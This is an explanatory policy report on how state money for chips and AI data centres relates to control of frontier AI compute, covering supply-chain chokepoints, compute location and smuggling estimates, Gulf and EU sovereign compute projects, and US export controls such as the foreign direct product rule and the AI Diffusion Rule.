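# State money for chips and data centres, and who ends up controlling frontier AI compute

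## How AI compute is made and what it means to control it

AI compute is the computing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, needs the largest amounts of it. Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses any AI chip's capacity as a number of Nvidia H100 chips, the model that most developers wanted in 2023. In the spring of 2026 the world had around 20 million H100-equivalents, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI, and much of what outsiders know about the quantities comes from it.)

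Governments have funded AI computing hardware and its forerunners since the 1970s, first through chip research, later through chip factories and now through AI data centres. They have mostly wanted national control over a technology they consider vital. Analysts disagree about whether the spending achieves this. Some think the state that pays gains control, while others think control stays with the state that supplies the chips or goes to a few companies regardless of who pays.

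State money comes in several forms. A research consortium is a group of competing firms that share research, often with public money. A subsidy is public money that a company gets for doing something the government wants, such as building a factory, without giving up any ownership. A state equity stake is a government's share of a company, with a claim on the profits and sometimes a vote. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund that often buys stakes abroad. An export licence, which involves no spending, is a government's permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country.

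In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) put subsidies and state investment under the heading "fund" and licensing under "restrict". They also report that, in 117 policy documents from around the world, roughly a third of all references to parts of the AI supply chain concern four of the 137 items on the full list. Public subsidy and state investment is one of the four. A third of the items are never mentioned. Governments write a good deal about money and much less about things like packaging processes and fabrication materials, even though some of the points where a supplier can cut off a buyer are in those areas.

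### From chip design to data centre

An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). It starts as a design, and the leading designers are American. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of total AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest. It lists Broadcom as Google's long-running partner, and Marvell and the Taiwanese firm Alchip among Amazon's partners. The engineers lay out the circuits with software from two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*, an undated online tool that is probably a few years old, puts the US share of chip design at 85% and China's at 5%.

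None of these designers has a factory that can make its AI chips. Each sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The foundry builds the chip on a silicon wafer in dozens of layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch the pattern in or lay down new material. The finest patterns need EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light. Air and glass absorb that light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors.

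Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. Their production is the clearest example of a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that buyers cannot replace and that one state or firm can close. Supply is tight even without a deliberate closure. ASML was forecasting restrictions in October 2026, according to Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US* (2026).

The foundry is nearly always TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes about 90% of advanced chips by MacroPolo's count. TSMC also has the leading-edge process, meaning the most advanced one in volume production at a given time. The AI chips in Epoch AI's component data are made with TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre processes. These names are labels for generations of technology, not measurements of any part of the chip. TSMC is expanding in Arizona, but most of its advanced production is still in Taiwan.

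An AI chip's processor does arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips mounted right beside the processor. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that share could be around 1% by 2028.

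Joining the processor to its memory is a separate manufacturing step called advanced packaging. TSMC does this too, using a technique called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and does nearly all of it in Taiwan. Wafers from Arizona have therefore mostly had to be flown to Taiwan before they could become working AI chips.

Any of these parts can run short. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) described the supply chain as increasingly strained, and *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called chip production a binding constraint on how fast anyone can build AI compute. Adding factory capacity takes years, so even a buyer with unlimited money has to wait in a queue, and someone else decides its order.

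Contract manufacturers then build the chips into servers. Most of these companies are Taiwanese, notably Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. They mount the chips on boards with ordinary processors, networking and cooling, and ship them as racks. Much of this work happens in Taiwan and Mexico. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) used a language model to sort US customs codes and found that these two countries account for about half of all US trade in AI-related products. Such products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Data-processing machines made up 33.5% of Taiwan's exports from January to August 2026, according to *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026). Those machines were worth about $190 billion.

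The racks are installed in a data centre, which needs a great deal of electricity, cooling and staff. American companies dominate this stage, above all the hyperscalers, the few firms that run cloud data centres on the largest scale. The world's largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, built on Huawei's own chips, has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites Oxford researchers who found data centres suited to advanced AI in only 32 countries.

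No country has the whole AI compute supply chain. The United States leads in chip design and data centres but depends on Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands for nearly every step in between. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China holds about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, yet Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Other governments besides the United States also influence who gets chips. *How chip export controls travel through the semiconductor supply chain* (Kazamuki Markets, 2026) traces Dutch and Chinese rules as well, and in June 2026 Taiwan was considering a criminal ban on AI chip exports to China (James, 2026, *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China*).

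### Five kinds of control

A government does not necessarily control what a company supplies just because the company has its headquarters or a factory in that country. Headquarters and production can also be in different countries. Swiss-based firms supply nine of the items on Liu and Turobov's list, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms supply one item, while four of the listed activities take place in Vietnam.

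For a data centre full of AI chips, "control" can mean at least five things:

1. Who owns the chips. The owner can sell them, move them or borrow against them, and collects the profit or the rent.
2. Who operates the data centre. The operator runs the machines or sells their capacity, and may not own them. Its staff hold the passwords, admit customers and can lock them out.
3. Whose law reaches it. A state can inspect, tax, seize or demand records if it has a jurisdictional hook, which is a legal ground for claiming authority over the data centre, such as its location or its operator's nationality. Two states can have hooks in the same building.
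4. Who can stop supply and replacement. This covers new chips, spare parts and software updates. The party may be a government that refuses an export licence or a firm that sells to somebody else first.
5. Who decides what is computed. Somebody chooses which models the chips train, which they run, and for whom. Often that is a tenant with a contract.

Different parties can control the same chips in different ways, as an invented case shows. A sovereign wealth fund in Abu Dhabi buys a large batch of Nvidia chips. An American cloud company operates the data centre outside Paris that houses them, and French law applies to the site. A developer in Berlin rents all the capacity to train a model. When the chips age, the US government can block the export of new ones.

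Suppose the parties have a dispute. The fund can sell its chips but cannot log in to them. The cloud company can cut off the developer's access within minutes. French authorities can search or close the building. American officials cannot physically switch off the hardware already installed, but they can block the next shipment, and they have some legal authority over the operator because it is an American company. While its contract lasts, the developer alone decides what the machines do, even though it neither owns nor physically controls any of them.

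Most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026).

Withholding replacement chips has no immediate effect, unlike locking a data centre's doors, but in this industry the effect grows quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock grows at the same pace, a data centre that holds 1% of it today and gets no new chips will hold about 0.06% in three years, even with every machine still running. It could still do plenty of useful work, but not work at the frontier.

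On November 19, 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised exports of advanced chips to two Gulf companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Both may buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). The two companies could already afford the chips, but before the authorisation they did not have US permission to receive them.

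### Where the chips have gone

Outsiders can measure some of the five kinds of control much better than others. The best current figures are for location, which mainly affects whose law applies. Epoch AI announced on October 27, 2026 that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

Epoch worked from customs records and data on domestic production. The approach depends on a convenient fact about the supply chain, as 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains in a Taiwanese news report: nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan. A chip bound for anywhere else has to leave the island, and normally leaves a customs entry when it does. The same report puts the US share at 78% for the first half of 2026 alone, and China's at about 18% if one counts chips instead of computing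 power, the gap being due to China's reliance on weaker models. (The report wrongly places Epoch at the University of Washington, so its extra figures deserve a little caution.)

Earlier estimates added up known computing clusters one at a time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used this method and put the American share at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%. But such cluster data cover only 10–20% of world capacity, and the Chinese numbers are a lower bound, as the Federal Reserve (2026) noted when it used them. Epoch's newer list of the largest AI data centres had more than 60 entries in July 2026, three of them in China, but even this list covers only about 27% of deployed compute (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Customs records should catch much more, and they give about the same American share, which is reassuring.

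Trade data have weaknesses of their own. Customs codes were not designed to track AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* uses a category that includes processors of every kind as a stand-in for them, and the category's top importer in 2023 was Hong Kong, which mostly ships them on. Chips also cross several borders, and trade data record each crossing. This is why South Korea, a major chipmaking country, imports more semiconductors from the United States than it exports there, as the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) notes. Customs forms also list value rather than computing power, so anyone estimating H100-equivalents has to make assumptions about which chips were in each shipment.

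Smuggling is the larger problem. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI found this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. An estimate based on Malaysia's export records would wrongly place those chips in Malaysia. Across all routes, Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total compute.

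This allows a rough check of the 10% figure. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The median smuggling estimate is about 3% of a world stock of 20 million, which brings the total to 8 or 9%. The low and high smuggling estimates give totals of roughly 7% and 13%. This is a weak test because the dates do not match exactly and both figures come from the same institute. Still, 10% looks about right, and no plausible amount of smuggling brings China close to the American share.

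The national shares do not show who uses the compute. Servers that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count towards Malaysia's share, and servers that a French company rents in Virginia count towards the US share.

In the headline figures, the United States and China together account for 82%, so the Gulf states have only part of the other 18%, which also covers Europe, Japan, India and everyone else. If the November 2025 licences allow each of the two companies to buy 35,000 GB300 chips, and one GB300 counts as about two and a half H100s, the total is around 175,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 1% of the world's stock in early 2026. A count of everything since 2022 will also be slow to reflect growth in a region that started late. Several economies in the Middle East and Asia are planning notable expansions through 2030, according to the Federal Reserve, and chips not yet shipped do not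 appear in customs records.

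## The view that states gain control by paying for capacity

Most countries have very little AI compute within their borders, and a growing number of governments are spending public money to change that. They want sovereign compute, which is AI compute that a state intends to keep under its own authority. The view behind this spending is that a state can gain control of compute much as it gains control of a railway, by paying someone to build it domestically.

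Nvidia was among the first to promote the idea, and it also sells most of the chips. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "every country needs sovereign AI". European politicians talk in similar terms. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in a September 2025 speech, "A European AI is essential for our future independence" (quoted in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories*, 2026). CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, which draws on a visit by US policy scholars in late 2024, reports that Peng Xiao, the head of G42 in Abu Dhabi, expects AI to become a utility at least as important as electricity and wants to build the "intelligence grid" that delivers it.

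### What a state hopes to get

States that pay for capacity hope most urgently to keep access to it in a crisis. Shelton (2026), in *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own*, quotes a European Commission report warning that dependence on the big cloud companies will "carry risks to service continuity". The danger is real because a cloud company can close an account, as Microsoft did to an Israeli military unit in 2025.

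But a data centre at home is exposed to whatever happens at home. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and the next day an Iranian drone hit an Amazon data centre in Dubai. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, reports that the strikes impaired two of Amazon's three UAE zones and caused outages at major banks and payment platforms. Amazon then advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. In that crisis, the safe place for a Gulf bank's systems was abroad. (Iran justified the strikes by saying that the US military ran AI systems on Amazon's infrastructure, so a locally operated site might have been a less likely target.)

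Keeping data under national law is a more modest aim, and paying for local capacity seems to achieve much of it. UAE law generally requires companies to store and process health data inside the country. G42's health subsidiary has collected about 700,000 DNA samples for a national genome project, and the resulting data has to be stored somewhere. G42 executives told the CSIS visitors that their software encrypts such data, so a foreign government with legal authority over the cloud operator could obtain it but not read it. If that's right, the UAE gets real protection from a fairly small amount of compute, without needing frontier quantities.

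Governments also want their citizens to have AI skills. Saudi Arabia set out in late 2024 to train a million citizens in AI and passed the target within a year, according to Alexander.

Finally, capacity gives a state something to bargain with. Emirati officials and executives told the CSIS visitors that their country was a "gateway to the Global South" for American companies. G42 now offers other governments "digital embassies", data centres on Emirati soil where the client's law is supposed to govern its data. Alexander thinks that after the war Washington may have to work harder to keep its Gulf partners, perhaps by making chip exports easier.

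### The argument in three premises

The case for paying comes down to three claims:

1. Compute is scarce and strategic, so a state that lacks it is at a disadvantage.
2. The companies that build it are short of capital and energy.
3. Whoever supplies the missing capital and energy can set terms, for example about location, applicable law and who gets to use the machines.

The first premise is reasonably well supported for now, because chips are scarce and governments already treat access to them as a matter of national power. It would weaken if chips became plentiful, and falling resale prices for older chips would be a useful sign of that.

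There is good evidence for the second premise too. According to Alexander, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta planned to invest a combined $650 billion in 2026, more than four times what they spent in 2023, and even the largest firms were borrowing heavily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had objected on ethical grounds to engaging on AI with non-democratic countries, but in 2025 he changed course and told staff that without Gulf money "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier." The terms Gulf funds got for such investments will show how badly the companies needed the money.

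The premise is incomplete, because builders are also short of chips, memory and packaging, which a state with only money and power stations can't supply. China's chip funds are a good test, because China has plenty of capital and electricity. If it still falls short on frontier compute, the main constraint is something other than money or power.

The argument then depends on its third premise, which doesn't follow from the other two. A bank that finances a builder desperate for cash usually earns interest without getting to run the building. So the most relevant evidence is what states received in return for their money. Relevant cases include the chip research consortia of Japan and the United States, manufacturers that states founded or rescued, such as TSMC, and the data centres now going up in the Gulf.

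### Why the Gulf states think they are well placed

If the argument holds for any states, it should hold for the Gulf monarchies, which have much of what is missing according to the second premise.

Gulf sovereign wealth funds manage over $5 trillion, according to an estimate Alexander uses, and the region sent $313 billion of capital abroad in 2024. Xiao estimates that a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs $45 billion, including chips and energy supply. At that price, the 5-gigawatt campus that Abu Dhabi announced in 2025, which includes Stargate UAE, would cost about $225 billion, or less than 5% of the funds' assets. The war has strained some budgets. In March 2026, Alexander expected sizeable deficits that year in Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar, but he knew of no cancelled domestic AI projects.

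Energy is cheap and the supply is growing. A Saudi solar project awarded in October 2025 will sell power at 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the second-lowest solar price on record. CSIS cites a forecast by PwC, a consultancy, that the UAE will be able to generate 26.6 gigawatts in 2030 and will use 21.2. The 5-gigawatt campus would take nearly all of the 5.4-gigawatt surplus, so Abu Dhabi would have to keep building power plants, which it is doing. Heat makes the region's data centres less efficient. They draw about 1.8 units of electricity for each unit that reaches the computers, against a world average of 1.54.

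The Gulf states also build fast. Khazna, G42's data centre company, planned to finish a 100-megawatt site in 15 to 18 months. Governments control the grid and the land, and they face almost no local opposition, partly because political protest is rare.

The claim that they build cheaply is less convincing. CSIS reports a price of $272 million for that site and suggests Khazna may build for about a quarter of the global average. But Khazna's chief executive gave an average of $8 million to $12 million per megawatt for a group of new sites, which would make a 100-megawatt site cost around $1 billion. The American average is $10 million to $11 million per megawatt, so the Gulf has no clear cost advantage in construction on those figures.

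The Gulf's location is also an advantage. Undersea cables through the region carry about a fifth of the world's data, so a Gulf data centre can answer users in Africa, Central Asia and Eastern Europe with less delay than one in the United States. The shorter delay matters for running models but hardly at all for training them.

The governments say their goals are mostly economic. Emirati strategists told the CSIS visitors that they aim to get 20% of non-oil GDP from AI by 2031. Semafor's *Gulf AI deals in 2025 reveal ambitious national strategies* (2025) reports that Gulf governments see AI as a way to diversify their economies and raise productivity. Saudi Arabia has a national AI company, Humain, and a target of 6.6 gigawatts within a decade. Qatar's new company, Qai, has a $20 billion joint venture. These are large plans for a region that had about 1 gigawatt of data centres installed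 or under construction at the end of 2024, mostly for ordinary cloud work. A state could meet these goals without controlling much, so long as the data centres make money and people use them.

### Europe and India

The European Union has neither cheap energy nor a sovereign fund on the Gulf scale, so it is trying to gain influence as a customer. On July 30, 2026 it invited bids to build up to seven AI data centres, which it calls "gigafactories". The planned investment is about €30 billion, with €10 billion from public money and the rest private, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). The stated aim is for Europe to develop advanced AI on its own infrastructure, in line with its own rules and values.

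As Open Future explains, the EU and its member states commit in advance to buying computing time once a site is running, rather than paying for buildings or chips. The EU's share can be at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match it. Private consortia pay up front, own the sites and find customers for the remaining capacity.

Those customers may be American, because the tender allows the big cloud companies to be anchor customers. The services they run there may fall outside the site's sovereignty conditions. Open Future, a European digital policy group, sees a contradiction here, because some of the companies with enough demand to make the sites viable are the ones Europe wants to depend on less. The chips will mostly be American too, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. European law would apply to the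 sites, and public bodies would decide how to use the time they had bought. That control is worth having, but it would not extend to the other kinds of control.

Scale is another problem. Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry body, lists four sites with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. If each chip equals two and a half H100s, 600,000 chips would be 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about 7.5% of the world's stock in spring 2026. But the sites will probably not open before 2028, and if the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the same chips would be little more than 1% of it by that spring. Newer chips would raise that share somewhat. The EU has committed only the first €1 billion of its funding so far, and a further €4 billion depends on the budget after 2027.

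An informal call had produced 77 proposals for 60 sites, according to the European Commission's *AI Gigafactories*. No formal bids had arrived by October 22, when the Commission moved the deadline from November 12 to December 3, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported. The lack of bids alone means little, because bidders often wait until the last days. More significantly, in November EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU's supercomputing body, gave bidders for the four smaller sites until February 2027 because some member states had not yet settled their budgets.

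India is spending much less. Its IndiaAI Mission has about $1.14 billion for public compute and for AI tools in Indian languages, according to Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*. The two authors, who work at the consultancy Accenture, also turn the case for such spending into a formal model. They score a country's AI sovereignty as a weighted sum of four capacities, each between 0 and 1: data, compute, models and norms (how well AI fits local languages and values). Compute capacity is

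C = 1 − e^(−ax)

where x is spending on compute and a measures how well the country turns money into capacity. Returns diminish: if a certain budget gets a country to 0.5, doubling it gets the country to 0.75. Data and compute also reinforce each other, because the score for models includes a bonus proportional to their product. A country that buys chips but neglects its data therefore gets less out of them.

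In this formula, enough money always brings C close to 1. A supplier that refuses to sell can at most lower a, which makes progress more expensive but doesn't stop it. For a country that imports all its AI chips, something like C = c(1 − e^(−ax)) seems more realistic, where the supplier sets c, a ceiling below 1 that C cannot exceed however much the state spends. The original formula simply assumes the third premise. Singh and Sengupta do list dependence on foreign semiconductors among India's main limitations. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a state picks the parts of AI it must control and accepts dependence for the rest.

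### The comparison with oil

Yew and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and a historian, compare today's sovereign AI deals with twentieth-century oil concessions in the Gulf. American and British companies, which also promised to modernise the region, contracted for exclusive rights over oil-bearing land.

Yew and colleagues find several parallels between Nvidia and earlier oil companies. Aramco, then an American company, presented itself as Saudi Arabia's partner in building a modern state, and Nvidia also talks of partnership. In Iran, the company that is now BP calculated royalties with intricate formulas, which kept disputes focused on how to divide the profits rather than who should control the oil. Oil companies taught local workers to run their machinery but did most of the engineering and research elsewhere. New contracts in the 1970s gave the host states formal ownership,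 but many still couldn't scrutinise what the companies were doing. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk when Nvidia trains a country's engineers on Nvidia's own tools, some of which need a licence priced by the number of chips. They want governments to measure how much technology a deal transfers.

This history is a warning, but it could also encourage supporters of sovereign compute. The host states eventually gained control of their oil by nationalising it. Aramco now belongs to the Saudi state, and the proceeds are paying for data centres. Perhaps a bad contract is just the first stage in gaining control.

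The comparison with oil probably doesn't extend that far. A state that takes over an oil field still has the oil in its ground, and foreign companies have to come back and negotiate for it. If a state took over a data centre, it would have ageing imported chips and need replacements from the suppliers it had just antagonised. Without new chips, its share of the world's compute would soon be negligible. Yew and colleagues acknowledge part of this difference, noting that oil companies came to get a resource from the host, whereas AI companies come offering one.

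The Gulf states do have gas, sun and land at home, but AI builders can find electricity in many places. Alexander cites an estimate that the United States had about 15 gigawatts of AI compute at the start of 2026 and will have 50 by 2028. Abu Dhabi's whole campus would equal a tenth of the 2028 figure, so losing it would hurt the builders without stopping them. The Gulf states also have no common AI policy and may be competing with one another, whereas the oil producers of 1973 coordinated their output. Their one clear gain since the concession era is that they now provide the capital themselves.

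Fighter aircraft are a closer comparison. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) point out that a state which buys aircraft it cannot design and build will always rely on a foreign partner, and that a small modern fleet can beat a larger one that is several generations older. Such a state still has a real air force as long as the spare parts arrive, and usually gets decades of use from each aircraft. AI chips become outdated much sooner, so a state that buys them needs its supplier's goodwill again within a few years.

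## The view that control stays with the state that supplies the chips

A state that imports its AI chips has to go back to the supplier every few years, so some analysts conclude that the supplier keeps control, whoever paid for the data centre. By the supplier they usually mean the United States, and they rely on a theory from research on banking and the internet.

### Hubs that a state can watch or close

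In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran, and many of the penalties applied to foreign companies with no presence on American soil. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) try to explain where that kind of power comes from. They argue that globalisation concentrated power because global networks tend to grow hubs. Many scholars had expected globalisation to spread power, since every country would come to depend on many others.

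A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. Newcomers prefer to connect to hubs, the nodes that already have many ties, partly because a service is more useful when more people use it and partly because well-connected nodes learn faster, so an early lead grows. Once almost everyone uses the same hub, leaving it is only worthwhile if many others leave too. Companies build hubs for efficiency and profit, but a government with authority over a hub can later use it to put pressure on other countries.

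One of Farrell and Newman's two main cases is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks founded it in 1973, largely because they feared depending on a system owned by one New York bank. It served about 500 firms in 1977 and about 11,000 in 2016. A government with authority over such a hub can monitor what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people can observe everyone else. The government can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

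Besides authority over the hub, a government needs laws and agencies that let it act. As long as they agreed, the United States and its allies could monitor SWIFT and close it to others. In the other main case, the internet, American agencies could get information from the big companies, but they had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

The idea has since spread well beyond finance. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, a collection he edited with Farrell and Newman, defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. That definition could apply to companies as well as states. Farrell and Newman's *Underground Empire* (2023) brought the argument to general readers, according to The Japan Times' *Weaponized AI interdependence* (2025).

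ASML, TSMC and Nvidia are obvious hubs in the chip supply chain. Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint. He puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market above 85%, close to the dollar's share of nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions. Google and Amazon, which also design AI chips, are American too, so Washington's position is stronger than Nvidia's.

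Chips are almost the reverse of the internet case. The United States has laws and an agency for cutting buyers off, but it sees rather little of what happens to chips after they are sold. Chips can change hands after they leave the factory, whereas every payment has to pass through SWIFT. Epoch AI's wide range for smuggled chips gives an idea of how little the United States sees.

### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

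An Nvidia chip can travel from Taiwan to Riyadh without ever entering the United States. Washington still has a say over the shipment because of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology. The text is in BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024). (BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is the Commerce Department office that licenses exports of chips and other civilian goods with military uses.)

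For AI chips, the rule works roughly like this:

1. The chip has to be on the control list. The main entry for AI chips, numbered 3A090, covers data-centre chips from about the level of Nvidia's A100 upwards.
2. The chip has to be a "direct product" of American technology, in one of two ways. It may come straight from listed American technology or software, as a chip does when Nvidia designs it. Or it may come from a factory that has at least one essential machine derived from such technology, even if the machine itself comes from another country.
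3. The destination has to be within the rule's scope. In 2024 this meant that the seller knew the chip was going to a listed country (China and several Gulf states were on the list), or to a company anywhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. In January 2025, BIS extended the scope to the whole world.
4. If the chip passes all three tests, US export law applies to it. The exporter then has to check whether this buyer needs a licence, and if so BIS can refuse one.

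The factory test makes the rule powerful by extending it to chips that no American designed. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* gives high-bandwidth memory as an example. Samsung and SK Hynix are South Korean, but they make all their chips with American equipment, so the United States can require a licence when they sell advanced memory to China. Licence applications face a "presumption of denial", which in practice comes close to a ban.

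The same test would cover a chip made by TSMC for a state-funded designer in Abu Dhabi or Paris. A government therefore can't avoid American export law just by paying for its own chip designs. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that BIS also presumes an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip if the agency hasn't approved its designer, and that in November 2026 the agency left chip manufacturers fewer ways to show otherwise.

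A version for chipmaking machines goes further. Since December 2024, it has applied to certain foreign-made machines that contain even one American chip, and a chip counts as American if American machines helped make it. Allen and Goldston (2025) point out in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export* that this definition covers effectively every chip in the world.

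### What limits that reach

The effect of American legal authority over a Taiwanese factory depends on the factory's willingness to comply. TSMC has good reasons to comply, since it needs American machines and sells to American designers. Allied governments also matter. Allen and Goldston find that these governments generally have no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, although most could control more chips and equipment than they do. This is partly because they lack will and enforcement capacity, and Chinese officials have repeatedly threatened countries that were thinking of joining the American controls.

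How much the United States needs its allies depends on the step in the supply chain. If only one company makes a product, as ASML does with EUV machines, authority over that company is enough. If American, Japanese and Dutch firms make competing tools, an American refusal to sell works only if the other two countries refuse too. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that when she set rules she had to make sure China couldn't buy the same things from Japan, Korea or Europe.

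Rules also take time to catch up with products. After the first big controls in October 2022, Nvidia sold China slightly weaker chips that BIS later described as nearly as good for training AI models. BIS restricted those chips a year later, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model on chips of this kind. The rules also leave other routes open deliberately. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists some advanced chips under licence, computing through third parties, older manufacturing technology and training for Chinese staff.

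The supplier state's control also depends on enforcement. The rule for AI chips depends on what the seller knows about the destination, so smugglers have a reason to order through reputable buyers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion among chip analysts, the consultant Jimmy Goodrich said BIS had quite limited capacity to enforce its rules. Export licences also apply to goods, but a customer in Shanghai can rent a chip that stays in Malaysia. BIS tried to close this gap in November 2026.

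The controls still have some use. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which draws lessons from Cold War export controls, reports that the controls on China left its chipmakers short of equipment, with severe bottlenecks and few usable chips. Controls can do the other side a lot of damage even when some goods get through. But slowing a buyer down is less than full control, and the United States needs other states' help to keep the controls working.

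### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration made the clearest attempt to use this power worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in its last week in office, in January 2025. The rule aimed to limit adversaries' access to what they would need for advanced AI and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

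Lennart Heim, then at the think tank RAND, explained on ChinaTalk that the rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 friendly nations were in the top tier and could buy chips freely. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes were in the bottom tier and, as before, could not buy any. The rationing applied mainly to the middle tier, which contained nearly every other country, including India, Brazil, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states.

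A buyer in the middle tier had three options. It could order up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents with little more than a notification. It could apply for an ordinary licence, but chips licensed this way counted towards a national cap of roughly 50,000. For larger orders, the operator had to become a "validated end user" by proving that its sites were secure, accounting for its chips twice a year and accepting inspections. BIS also showed an interest in having companies check a chip's location by timing a signal's round trip to it.

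The cap amounted to about 20,000 GB300s, enough for a data centre of perhaps 40 to 60 megawatts, or about 1% of the campus planned in Abu Dhabi. The November 2025 licence for G42 alone was for up to 1.75 times the cap.

The rule also treated companies differently by nationality. A company from a top-tier country could qualify once and then build across the middle tier, but G42 would have needed a separate authorisation for each country, including its own. Heim thought the system might reduce paperwork for Microsoft, which until then had needed a licence for every shipment to the UAE. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, suggested that a country like Brunei would end up renting from Amazon instead of building its own capacity. So the rule would have favoured American operators over state-funded ones, even in countries that had the money to build.

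Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule, but on May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it and planned to rescind it. The department called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start. Also on May 13, Commerce issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. The administration was evidently willing to apply its export controls worldwide, at least against a competitor.

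The Diffusion Rule legally remained in place for another 18 months. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, whether the May 2025 announcement was a rule. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that it was, so Commerce should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress.

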